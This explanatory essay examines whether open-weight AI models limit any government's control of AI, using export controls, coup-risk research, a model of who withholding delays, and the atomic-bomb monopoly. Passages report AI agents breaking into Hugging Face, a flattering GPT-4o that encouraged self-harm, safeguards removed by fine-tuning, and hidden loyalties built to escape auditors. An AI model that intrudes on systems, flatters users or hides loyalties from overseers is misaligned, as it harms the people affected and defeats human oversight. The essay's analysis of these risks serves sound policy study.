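# Open-weight AI models as a limit on any government's control of AI

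## What open weights are, and what it would mean for a government to control AI

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it work. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, and people can use it only as a service. In September 2026, Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a curated index, listed 817 open-weight models from 270 organisations, and the best of them trailed the best closed models by months. Foreigners and private citizens already hold working copies of models nearly as strong as the best closed ones, which raises the question of whether a president or a government could keep AI to itself, as the United States tried to do with the atomic bomb after 1945.

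### Weights, closed models and open ones

A language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The software turns the tokens into numbers, then multiplies and adds them with the model's weights, in an order the architecture fixes, to get a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The weights are close to random before training. Training adjusts them in small steps, over enormous amounts of text, until the probabilities fit what people wrote. Running the trained model to get output is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further through a much shorter round of training on chosen examples.

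Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and office work, on 1 December 2026. It has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). At one byte per weight, the file is about 1.1 terabytes and fits on an external hard drive. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research by more than a hundred experts. Anyone who downloads the file gets the result of that spending without repeating it.

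Precise definitions of "open" and "closed" models depend on what the user receives. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. The hidden procedure may include filters and more than one model. An open-weight model comes with the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Access to closed models varies. Some companies give outsiders no access, some offer a chat application, and some let customers' own programs send requests to the model. OpenAI has even let customers fine-tune GPT-5, but Bengio and colleagues still count it as closed because customers never get the weights.

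Many people call open-weight models "open source", which overstates what the developers have given away. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI. It requires an account of the training data as well as the weights and the code. Analysts checked sixteen notable open releases for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included that account. A public consortium in Switzerland, however, trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code together. The label can also matter legally. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that the European Union's AI Act may exempt models under an open-source licence from some reporting and oversight. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users cannot reproduce a model from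 scratch without the data and code. Someone who holds only the weights can run and alter the model, but has to wait for the publisher to make the next one.

Licences vary as well. Amazon allows free commercial use of Ergo, subject to its acceptable-use policy, while Meta attaches restrictive conditions to its Llama models. Chinese developers tend to use more permissive licences. Among releases with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of the Chinese ones and 29% of the American ones carry the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, both of which permit almost any use. These figures come from *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that wants American laboratories to publish more. It is unclear how much licence terms restrain a determined user. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Özcan and colleagues report allegations that the Chinese military used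 its models anyway.

### What a downloaded copy allows

Someone with the weights can run the model on any large enough computer, owned or rented, and the developer does not see their questions and cannot refuse them. Hugging Face, the main site where developers exchange models, benefited from this in July 2026. AI agents that turned out to be OpenAI's had broken into its systems, and when the staff asked closed frontier models ("frontier" means the most capable at a given date) to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own servers, according to the Manhattan Institute.

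Anyone who has the weights can also adapt the model. Fine-tuning takes far less computing than the original training, and people use it to fit models to minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes. Because models learn to refuse dangerous requests through training, fine-tuning can also remove those refusals. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, refer to thousands of text models that users have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Developers can release filters with the weights, but users can easily switch them off.

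Finally, the holder can copy the file, pass it on and keep it even if the publisher later withdraws it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. OpenAI later published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, and it cannot take those copies back. Hosting sites can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real barrier to casual users, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

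This permanence also has a drawback for the holder. A downloaded copy stays as it was, flaws included. If the publisher stops releasing new models, its users are left with an old one that is worth less each time a better model comes out.

### Who publishes open weights in late 2026

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. Anews names DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), MiniMax and Z.ai (GLM). PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* adds Tencent, with its Hy4, and reports that Moonshot has released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The American publishers include Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, which plans to release Nemotron 4 Super in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*. Europe's main entrant is the French company Mistral, which has released the weights of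 its Large 4. In an interview in Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026), an Amazon vice president justified the company's Ergo by citing a "miss in the market" for an American open-weight model from a company of Amazon's reputation. National labels describe these models only loosely, however. Amazon's cloud service rents out models by DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, Mistral is a partner in Nvidia's new model, and the Manhattan Institute says that developers built some of the largest American open releases of 2026 on Chinese models.

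### Four meanings of control

The executive is the president or government of a state together with the agencies it directs. The legislature, the courts and private firms are outside it. People who argue about whether an executive can control AI often mean different things by the word, and at least four meanings are worth keeping apart:

- Possession: nobody else has the capability. The United States was in this position with the atomic bomb until the Soviet test of 1949.
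- Denial: the executive can cut others off from the capability. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the American company Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its closed models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, an order that Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, describes.
- Priority: the executive, or the country it governs, has the capability earlier than others or on a larger scale. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China in order to "maintain an edge", in the words of ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026).
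- Direction: the executive decides how people inside its own state use the capability. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services, which cover matters such as content and users' rights, apply to open and closed models alike, as Özcan and colleagues note.

Publishing a model's weights ends exclusive possession of that model almost by definition. It doesn't affect stronger models that a government or company has kept private, so a government's executive branch could in principle alone have the most capable models while everyone has the next most capable ones.

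A government can deny people access to a model only if someone can switch it off. Anthropic could do this, but had no way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers, including Americans. The order therefore cut off far more people than it named. No company could carry out such an order for gpt-oss-120b. Khawam accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work if officials apply them at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious chokepoint, and in November 2026 the American government extended its chip rules to cover remote use of servers in other countries.

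Priority means having a capability earlier or using it at a larger scale, and open weights directly reduce only the first advantage. If a university with a hundred chips and an intelligence agency with a hundred thousand download the same model on the same day, both have the capability, but the agency can run about a thousand times as many copies.

Direction depends mostly on law and on the police and inspectors who enforce it. A state can forbid its citizens to use a model that they already have on their own machines, but it may not notice a breach, because nobody can monitor open-weight models centrally in the way a provider monitors its own service. Rules about particular uses are easier to enforce than rules about having the file. For example, a power company is easier to inspect than a laptop. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended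 a rule about particular uses in November 2026. It would bar new deployments of Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure, national security systems and other sensitive applications unless their safeguards had been independently evaluated.

### A nation's monopoly and an executive's monopoly

A nation has a monopoly when no other state has the capability. An executive has a monopoly when no one else in its country, including the legislature, courts, firms and citizens, has the capability or can use it without permission. Writers on AI and power easily confuse the two. A national monopoly can end while the executive's continues. The Soviet test ended the American monopoly on the bomb, but it brought no American company or citizen closer to having one.

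A country can also have a national monopoly without an executive one. If only American companies had frontier models, the United States would have a national monopoly, but its president would have only what those companies chose or were required to give him. To get an executive monopoly, he would have to bring the companies under his command through licensing, purchase or decree.

Foreign open-weight models are especially important here because an executive may be able to stop its own companies from publishing models, but it has no such authority over a company in Hangzhou or Paris. When that company publishes a model, foreign governments and the executive's own opponents can get it at the same time. An executive that wanted a monopoly at home would then have to act against the people who use the model or the firms that host it for them, and there are usually more of these than there are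 companies publishing models.

### The claims

The claim that open weights limit governments comes in a strong and a weak form, and a third claim competes with both.

The strong claim is that no executive can monopolize AI, because open-weight models, especially foreign ones, and the fast copying of new capabilities will always give others access to equivalent AI.

Weak claim: an executive can monopolize AI, but open weights make the monopoly cost more and last a shorter time.

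A rival claim is that the spread of open weights shifts power rather than dispersing it, and that the beneficiaries are those who own computers, the foreign states whose companies supply the models, or governments themselves.

As stated, the strong claim covers every government and every meaning of control, so a single executive that effectively decides how its population uses AI would refute it for control as direction, but not for control as possession. The claim also assumes that companies will keep publishing weights. Manhattan Institute describes American open releases as voluntary and one-off, and the Chinese developers work under a government that could order them to stop. The weak claim is much harder to refute because it compares our world with one in which nobody published weights, which nobody can observe. Its importance depends on how much open weights shorten a monopoly, since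 it would be true whether they cut a ten-year monopoly to nine years or to three months.

Some support for the rival claim comes from writers who see real benefits in openness. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, discussed open models while the Biden administration was still weighing rules for them. It argued that they let more people work on AI without relying on a handful of rich companies, which makes an extreme concentration of power less likely, but added that many of those people lack the data and computing to make much use of them. The Manhattan Institute argues that whoever provides the models shapes what the rest of the world builds on them, and worries that the providers are now mostly firms subject to Beijing's laws and content rules. The institute has a policy to promote, and its own account of the market weakens this worry somewhat. Any company with servers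 can host a public model, and competition among hosts pushes the price toward the cost of computing. A supplier in that market cannot easily raise prices or cut customers off, though it can still influence users through the model's content and by deciding whether to publish another. The companies with servers have a more durable advantage, because a host needs the machines whichever model it runs.

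The weak and the rival claims can both be true. A dissident and the ministry that watches him can both use the weights for free, but the ministry usually has more computers. A government might therefore lose its monopoly and gain power over its citizens in the same year. Someone who counted only the people with access to a good model would conclude that power had become more dispersed.

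## The arguments that spreading weights limits state power, and the arguments that it does not

Wide access to AI can restrain a government only if exclusive access would have given it power it could not get otherwise. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, explains how exclusive access might provide such power. The report concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

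### Exclusive access and the seizure of power

Even dictators have always needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, and some of them may refuse an illegal order. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI would weaken this check in three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him alone. An executive at an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later adopts. A small group with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to plan and carry out a takeover.

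Open weights bear mostly on exclusive access. The argument about it has three premises:

- AI will become better than human experts at the things a small group needs to take over a country.
- If everyone had these abilities, different groups could keep each other in check.
- Access to the best AI is likely to narrow to a few people.

If these are true, a few people may become able to seize power, and sharing access would make it harder for them.

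Davidson and colleagues give several reasons to expect fewer people to have access to advanced AI. Rising costs push out smaller developers, and the first laboratory to automate AI research could pull far ahead of the rest. A government might merge the leading projects into one to keep the technology from terrorists and rival states. Inside a project, a chief executive or a head of state could demand an unrestricted version of the AI, citing productivity or national security, while ordinary researchers lose access once AI does their work.

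They also list evidence against narrowing, though they think it weaker. In one dataset of the most expensive models, four groups built every model from 2000 to 2020, and more than twenty groups appear after that. The computing needed to train a model to a fixed level of ability falls about threefold a year, so poorer groups can often reproduce a frontier ability one to two years later. Narrowing is the most testable of the three premises because observers can count the groups near the frontier and measure how far behind the others are.

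Davidson and colleagues accept that making every capability public would do the most to prevent exclusive access, but they think some capabilities are too dangerous to release to everyone. They would share strategic ability widely, and where it can't be fully public, they would include opposition parties and foreign governments among those with access. Hacking ability would go first to the people who secure critical systems and later to others. Military ability would stay restricted, with several government bodies overseeing it. Employees and outside auditors would get access to the AI that does AI research.

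A company can do all of this while keeping the weights on its own servers. Publishing the weights is cruder, because everyone who downloads them gets every ability the developer didn't keep out during training. It would also undo safeguards the report recommends. Downloaded copies could not be relied on to refuse to help with coups, and companies could not log and review suspicious use of them. The report therefore supports the idea that many parties should have strong AI, but it does not make a case for open weights.

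Wide access to good models would also do little to weaken a commander's control over an army of drones that obeyed only him. Citizens with such models might notice the danger sooner or argue against it better, but they would have to do so before the army adopted the drones.

### The argument from exit

Another argument that open weights limit state power is that they can make people less dependent on AI companies. If published models are good enough for people's needs, and people can get the computers to run them, neither a company nor a government pressuring it can cut off their access. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, describes the choice as one between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs". He is neutral on whether developers should publish weights, but he thinks the ways of staying independent without open weights are "fewer and harder".

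Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta are among more than a hundred signatories of an open letter in favour of open weights, according to Astral Codex Ten. Their interest is partly commercial, since a business that runs its own model can keep its data in-house and cannot be locked in by a supplier. The political argument is the same, with a government in the supplier's place. Its supporters can point to the Commerce Department's order of June 2026, which cut off Anthropic's customers from two closed models.

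One objection is that having a model's weights does not let people keep up as AI improves. Alexander says in Astral Codex Ten that he opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open in 2016 because he expected AI to consist of algorithms that anyone could take and develop, in which case everyone with the model could have been a frontier laboratory. Training turned out to need enormous amounts of computing, so people with an open-weight model today "can use it but not improve upon it". The best reply is that they can replace it when a better model comes out, and no single government controls all the publishers. An American ban on chip exports may slow the training of the next Chinese model, but it cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

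A second difficulty is that most people would have to rent a computer to run the strongest models, and a government can put pressure on its owner. Smaller models fit on machines that individuals own, and owners of larger machines compete across borders, so a government would have to pressure many of them. How much this limits a government's control depends on what the strongest models cost to run.

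The most awkward objection is that governments can also use open weights to avoid a supplier's restrictions. Davidson and colleagues count technically enforced terms of service among the few safeguards that a leader cannot remove alone. A closed developer can refuse to let a ministry use its model to track dissidents, and can build that refusal into the service, but the ministry can avoid the restriction by running an open model on its own servers. Defenders of open weights can answer that a government strong enough to do this could often pressure or buy a supplier anyway. That is plausible for large states with their own AI companies, but less so for a small state that would otherwise have to buy access from abroad. How officials respond when a supplier turns them down would be evidence on this point.

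### Who is delayed when a developer withholds a model

These arguments assume that keeping a model closed prevents somebody from getting it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines who that is, using a mathematical model of a laboratory that has built an AI useful for both attack and defence.

The laboratory can keep the AI on its own servers, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish it with safeguards, or publish it with almost none. Three groups respond to this choice. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to look for a substitute. Opportunistic attackers mostly lack the means and use whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many people and organisations that protect their own systems, often with little money.

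Each group finds an adequate substitute at some rate, which Commey calls λ (lambda). The rate covers every route: building a comparable model, stealing one, training on another model's outputs, buying access through intermediaries, or downloading a foreign release. If the rate is constant, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). Suppose that having the AI is worth q to the group. Publication gives it to everyone at once, so the expected gain from publication, measured t years later, is

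q × e^(−λt).

Withholding a model's weights matters only to the extent that people would lack the capability without them. If someone would certainly have found a substitute by a given date, publishing or withholding the weights makes no difference to what they can do on that date.

Commey's baseline values show how this works. The table gives the position after one year.

| Group | Rate λ | Usefulness q | Average wait if the laboratory withholds | Chance of having a substitute after one year | Expected gain from publication |
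|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.43 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.47 |

Although the AI is slightly more useful to the adversaries, publication adds more to the defenders, because more of them would still have been waiting for a substitute. Opportunistic attackers are the most important exception. If they have almost no way to get a substitute, λ, the rate at which a group would otherwise get one, is close to zero, and publication gives them nearly its full value. Different rates can also reverse the comparison between the adversaries and the defenders. When Commey sets λ at 0.2 for the adversaries and 1.5 for the defenders, with equal usefulness, publication adds 0.82 to the adversaries and 0.22 to the defenders.

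The model ranks the four policies by adding up the benefits of access and subtracting the harm, including a one-off penalty because published weights cannot be recalled. With the baseline values, the best policy is to give defenders the AI 1.72 years early and then publish. It scores −1.067, against −1.112 for publishing at once with safeguards, −1.459 for keeping the AI closed and −1.955 for publishing with almost no safeguards. That head start is close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, and he warns against reading it as a recommendation. A head start also helps little if defenders are slow. If they take two years on average to deploy protection and adversaries take three months to find a substitute, the chance that defenders finish first is at most one in nine, however long the head start.

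The numbers in the model are assumptions, not estimates, and Commey tested how much they matter. Across 2,048 combinations of values, publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6%, the head start in 31.3%, closed access in 18.3% and nearly unrestricted publication in 6.8%. Closed access was best in 7.7% of cases when he narrowed the range of values and in 32.3% when he widened it. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and don't measure how likely each policy is to be best in the real world.

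Commey's adversary is an outsider, but the same equations could describe an executive. A president who can order companies to hand over their models, or whose agencies can steal foreign ones, finds a substitute almost at once. If ordinary citizens find one at the defenders' rate, about half still have none after a year. Withholding the weights then leaves the government with a capability that many citizens lack, and publishing them closes that gap, at least in access to the model. Keeping the model closed also doesn't weaken a foreign state that already has a substitute, so any case for doing so has to rest on opportunistic misuse or on harm that nobody could later undo.

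Commey includes the risk of a government capturing closed AI in a one-off cost of keeping a model closed, which he sets at zero in the baseline. As he raises this cost across its range, the share of cases in which closed access is the best policy falls from about 26% to about 13%. Someone who worries about executive power would choose a higher value than someone who worries mainly about criminals, so the two could disagree even if they accepted every equation. Commey lists what researchers would have to measure first, including how long each group takes to get an adequate substitute and how often access leads to working protection.

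According to the subtitle of Vinicius Santana Gomes's *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), restricting access may undermine the safety it seeks to protect. Commey writes that Gomes examines how restriction creates dependency and displaces risk when computing is concentrated, but does not compare the effects on attackers and defenders group by group. Both papers argue that restriction has costs of its own, but neither shows that publishing weights is generally better.

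### A short lead that compounds

Open-weight models may give people a capability too late for it to limit state power. The argument that a leader could gain a decisive advantage starts from the possibility that AI systems will do AI research without human help, with each generation speeding up work on the next. If the leader keeps its best models private during that period, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in ability. The leader could then do something irreversible, such as disabling its rivals' weapons, before open models catch up.

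Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate by Davidson himself. He puts the chance at 40% that, in the first four months after AI research becomes fully automatic, better software alone brings as much progress as three years at recent rates. Three years separated GPT-2, which could barely keep a paragraph coherent, from ChatGPT. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at a hundred times human pace. They think that even a tenfold increase in overall speed would fit a decade of development into a year, and that the leader's advantage might last for years or indefinitely. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.)

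Alexander estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about six months. He argues in Astral Codex Ten that this lag is reassuring, because if closed models are under control and open ones are dangerous, society has six months to prepare. The lag would be just as useful to a leader who wanted to exploit it. If AI progress became ten times faster, six months would bring as much progress as five years would at today's rate.

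The best reply is that followers might speed up too. Once an open model can do AI research, anyone with enough chips can use it for that, and the leader's methods may leak or be copied. Followers would still start later, usually with fewer chips, so this reply is strongest if progress soon reaches limits that also hold back the leader.

Hendrycks and colleagues give a different reason to doubt that a lead would be decisive. They expect rival states to sabotage any project that seems close to dominance, first through spying and cyberattacks, then perhaps by striking its data centres if those fail. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If they are right, a government might fail to monopolize AI even if nobody published weights. But this would protect only rival states. A government's own citizens have no means of sabotaging its data centres, and it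 could still use whichever model it kept against them.

Whether progress compounds in this way, and whether the gap in ability widens as laboratories hand over more of their research to AI, are empirical questions. A constant six-month lag would not settle them, because the amount of progress made in six months can vary greatly.

### The same weights on unequal computers

If the value of AI depends on how many copies a person or government can run, giving everyone the same weights still leaves them unequal. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend both on how capable its AI systems are and on how many chips it has to run them. On this view, a government with large data centres keeps most of its advantage over citizens and poorer states after the best model becomes public.

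More computing can improve each answer as well as run more copies, so the gap is wider than the number of copies suggests. Davidson and colleagues cite results for OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. Its score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from around 20% to around 80% as OpenAI let it use more computing per question. An agency and a student with the same file might therefore get answers of different quality. Davidson and colleagues want their proposed rules against misuse to apply even where everyone has access to a model, if a few people hold the computing needed to get the most from it.

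The reply is that more computing helps with some tasks more than others. Commey gives weight to the number and variety of people who take part in defence, since each new maintainer knows a different piece of software, language or legal system. One organisation would not cover those areas by running more copies of its own defensive routine. Similarly, a journalist checking a government's accounts needs one careful reading, and a thousand more would add little. Watching everyone's messages, however, takes more computing as the population grows. Unequal computing would therefore favour the state most in mass surveillance and other bulk work, and least in work that depends on local knowledge.

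Commey assumes that wide participation brings benefits but doesn't measure them. Hendrycks and colleagues infer the importance of chips partly from a correlation of over 95% between the computing used to make a model and its benchmark scores. That correlation is strong evidence that chips matter for making models, but weaker evidence that a government with a hundred times the chips would have a hundred times the power, or even ten times.

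### Non-proliferation

The objections so far have been that open weights would fail to restrain governments. Hendrycks and colleagues add that releasing the weights of models with certain capabilities would be too dangerous. They argue that AI able to help design a pathogen or disable a power grid could cause harm on a vast scale, and that attackers have the advantage in these fields. They conclude that states should keep such AI, and the chips to run it, away from terrorists and small pariah states.

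Hendrycks and colleagues give examples to support their claim that attackers can have an advantage over defenders. Developing a cure takes much longer than releasing a virus. Operators of power and water systems may leave software unpatched for years because they cannot switch the systems off, or because the company that wrote the software no longer exists. Defenders have to find every hole, because an attacker needs only one. Hendrycks and colleagues derive from this a test for any technology with both civilian and military uses. Under the test, a technology that favours defence should spread widely. States should limit one that favours offence if the harm could be catastrophic. If it favours offence but the harm would stay local, the answer is open to debate.

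Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some models likely to appear soon might be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and they looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness. At that time, a handful of mostly American laboratories could have decided for much of the world whether such models were published. Chinese companies now publish most of the strongest open models, so an American laboratory that holds back has less effect.

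The best reply from opponents of non-proliferation is that the Chinese models are available to anyone and, by Commey's reasoning, restriction cannot delay people who already have a substitute. This reply is strongest for ordinary hacking, where good open models already exist and defenders use them too, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that frequently updated software, such as a web browser, can hold up fairly well against attacks. The reply is much weaker for any dangerous ability that no published model has yet, because restricting the first model with that ability could still delay people who have no substitute.

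One can support non-proliferation and still oppose a monopoly, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. They reject what they call the hands-off strategy, which includes continued publication of advanced American weights. They also reject a government project to monopolize advanced AI because, they argue, China would not wait passively for it to succeed. They want to keep strong AI from terrorists while several great powers hold it.

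Some proposals to stop the smuggling of advanced chips would require sellers to have licences that name each buyer, and owners to report every resale or move. Cameras would confirm that the chips were still in place. A chip could also check its own location and switch off its main functions if it had crossed a border without permission. But a government that knows where every powerful chip is, and can disable it, could also stop its own citizens from running large models, which would remove much of the freedom described in the exit argument. The effect would depend on who could order chips disabled, whether the rules covered only the largest machines, and whether a court could review their use.

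### Emergency powers

Publishing weights might also strengthen the state. According to the emergency-powers argument, open models will help criminals or terrorists do visible damage that frightens people, and governments will respond by taking broad new powers, which they are slow to give back.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and predicts that after billions of dollars of damage "everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI". He expects the same after a first small biological attack. He reasons that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a government will have a warning while the harm is still limited. But he notes that biological attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so the warning might never come.

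A ban on open weights would greatly extend state control, but it would still fall short of general emergency rule. Davidson and colleagues describe how a government might go further. War, a pandemic or political instability might lead a head of state to deploy AI quickly under emergency powers, with little oversight from other branches of government. They also think fear of terrorists and rival states could lead a government to gather AI development into a single project, the arrangement they most want to avoid.

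Closed models can cause emergencies too. OpenAI traced the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face mainly to an internal research model that it had not released, and the Commerce Department's June 2026 order concerned closed models. If governments use any frightening AI incident to justify taking control of AI, keeping weights closed will not prevent that, and closed models are easier for them to take over. A ban on open weights would also leave existing copies in place. But officials determined to enforce the ban would have to search private computers and monitor the companies that rent out large ones, so they might gain considerable power over their own citizens while failing to remove the models.

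Evidence on this will be hard to interpret because there are few incidents, and a government that reacts harshly to an incident with an open model might have reacted just as harshly to one with a closed model. It would help to know whether new powers lapse when the emergency ends and whether they target open models in particular.

### Making the government coup-proof instead

If the danger is that one person will control too much AI, it may be better to divide that control than to give everyone a copy of the model. This argument assumes that legislatures, courts and auditors can keep control of powerful AI divided, and that this is less dangerous than publishing the weights. Davidson and colleagues come closest to this position, although they also want several companies to keep developing frontier models.

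They propose that if a government does centralise AI development, legislative committees, courts and, if possible, allied governments should oversee the project, and several organisations should be allowed to sell access to what it builds. They also propose that the army should buy its AI from more than one supplier, and that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. They say models used by the state should follow the law and not serve a party's interests, and that outside testers should try to make them break these rules.

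Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many such arrangements on the way to seizing power. But they argue that some are beyond any one person's reach, and that the others become harder to remove once they are established and people understand the reasons for them. A ruler cannot withdraw published weights from everyone who has a copy, so weights have an advantage over an oversight committee. But a committee, unlike published weights, can block the purchase of drones that obey one man.

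Open models might improve oversight. Davidson and colleagues worry that auditors will miss hidden loyalties because the company under audit has much stronger AI than they do, and that a sole developer's own AI could not be trusted to do the audit. A legislature that can run an independent model on its own machines does not have to depend on the people it is checking. The lag is again a problem, because a model six months behind might expose a crude hidden loyalty but might miss one that a much stronger system had designed to escape notice.

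## Two earlier attempts at control: the atomic bomb and strong encryption

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and its politicians had to decide how to keep it from other countries and who would control it at home. In the 1990s American officials tried to stop strong encryption, software that makes messages unreadable to anyone without the key, from spreading abroad. A published AI model takes a costly industrial effort to make, as the bomb did, but it is a file that anyone can copy, like encryption software.

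### How the United States kept the bomb to itself

An atomic bomb needs either plutonium or uranium enriched in uranium-235, an isotope that makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Separating that isotope takes very large plants, and plutonium has to come from reactors. The American government owned these plants during the war, and the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* kept them in public hands. The Act set up an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The Commission became the sole owner of every plant able to produce enough material for a bomb in a reasonable time. It also took ownership of all enriched uranium and plutonium in the country, including any that a private laboratory might make later. Anyone moving more than trivial amounts of mined uranium needed a licence.

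Congress treated knowledge in the same way. It defined Restricted Data as all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power, except whatever the Commission chose to release. Lawyers later took this to mean that such information is "born secret", even when someone outside the government works it out. A person who passed it on to help a foreign country could go to prison for twenty years, and one who meant to injure the United States could be executed. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the 1946 Act and its 1954 successor are the only American statutes that set up a programme to restrict information.

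The government also tried to buy up the world's uranium through the Combined Development Trust, which the United States and Britain formed in 1944 under General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme. To hide the spending from Congress, officials moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account, according to the Nuclear Museum. In a December 1945 letter, Groves (1945) reported that the Trust's countries controlled 97% of the output of the countries then mining uranium, a figure historians sometimes misreport as 97% of the world's known uranium. He put their share of the large, low-grade deposits that might be mined in ten years' time, if cost were no object, at only 35%. The Soviet Union and Argentina had the rest of those deposits, and Groves thought complete control impossible.

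Britain and Canada had worked on the Manhattan Project and expected to share the results. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, traced how the partnership broke down in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. In November 1945 President Truman and the two prime ministers signed a statement in favour of "full and effective cooperation". When Britain asked for help with its reactors, Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science. Canada also objected, and its diplomat Stone (1946) pointed out that his government had given the Americans full information about its own work. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 then made most sharing a crime. Brown explains in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* that the Act's definition of Restricted Data covered civilian as well as military information.

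Britain still had uranium to bargain with. Under an arrangement of July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, and Britain piled up more than it could use while American plants ran short. Under a new deal in January 1948, the United States got most of the ore and Britain got information in nine agreed areas, which was less than it wanted. The Act gave Britain another reason not to depend on Washington, but it did not cause the British bomb, tested in 1952, because Britain had announced its plutonium reactors before Congress passed the Act.

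Some American officials wanted to replace the monopoly with international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) covers seven such proposals from July 1944 to June 1946. The best known is the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946. A panel led by David Lilienthal drafted it, and a State Department committee under Dean Acheson published it. The panel argued that inspectors could not police nationally owned plants, because the same material can be used for power and for bombs. It proposed that an international authority should own the mines and run the dangerous plants itself, so that any government seizing one would alert everyone else. The American version presented to the United Nations that June added punishments that no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet government wanted existing bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed.

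### Forecasts of a Soviet bomb

How long the monopoly would last mattered for American diplomacy and military planning. Michael Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects many of the forecasts of when it would end, and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, by the CIA historian Donald Steury (2005), reviews the official ones. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

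| When | Who | Forecast for the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Groves, to the War Department | 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | perhaps 6 years |
| November 1945 | Groves, to the Senate | 15 to 20 years if the work was completely secret |
| December 1945 | Arthur Vandenberg, senator | perhaps 2 years |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 5 years |
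| October 1946 | The CIA's forerunner | between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | 1952 at the earliest, possibly not before 1970 |
| 24 August 1949 | CIA | mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

People with more access to secrets tended to give longer and less accurate forecasts for a Soviet bomb. Groves knew how much uranium he had bought and how hard the engineering had been, and he had a low opinion of Soviet engineers. Irving Langmuir, a chemist who had visited the Soviet Union and thought well of its scientists, came closer than almost anyone with a guess of three years, which Time's *World War III Preview* reported soon after the war.

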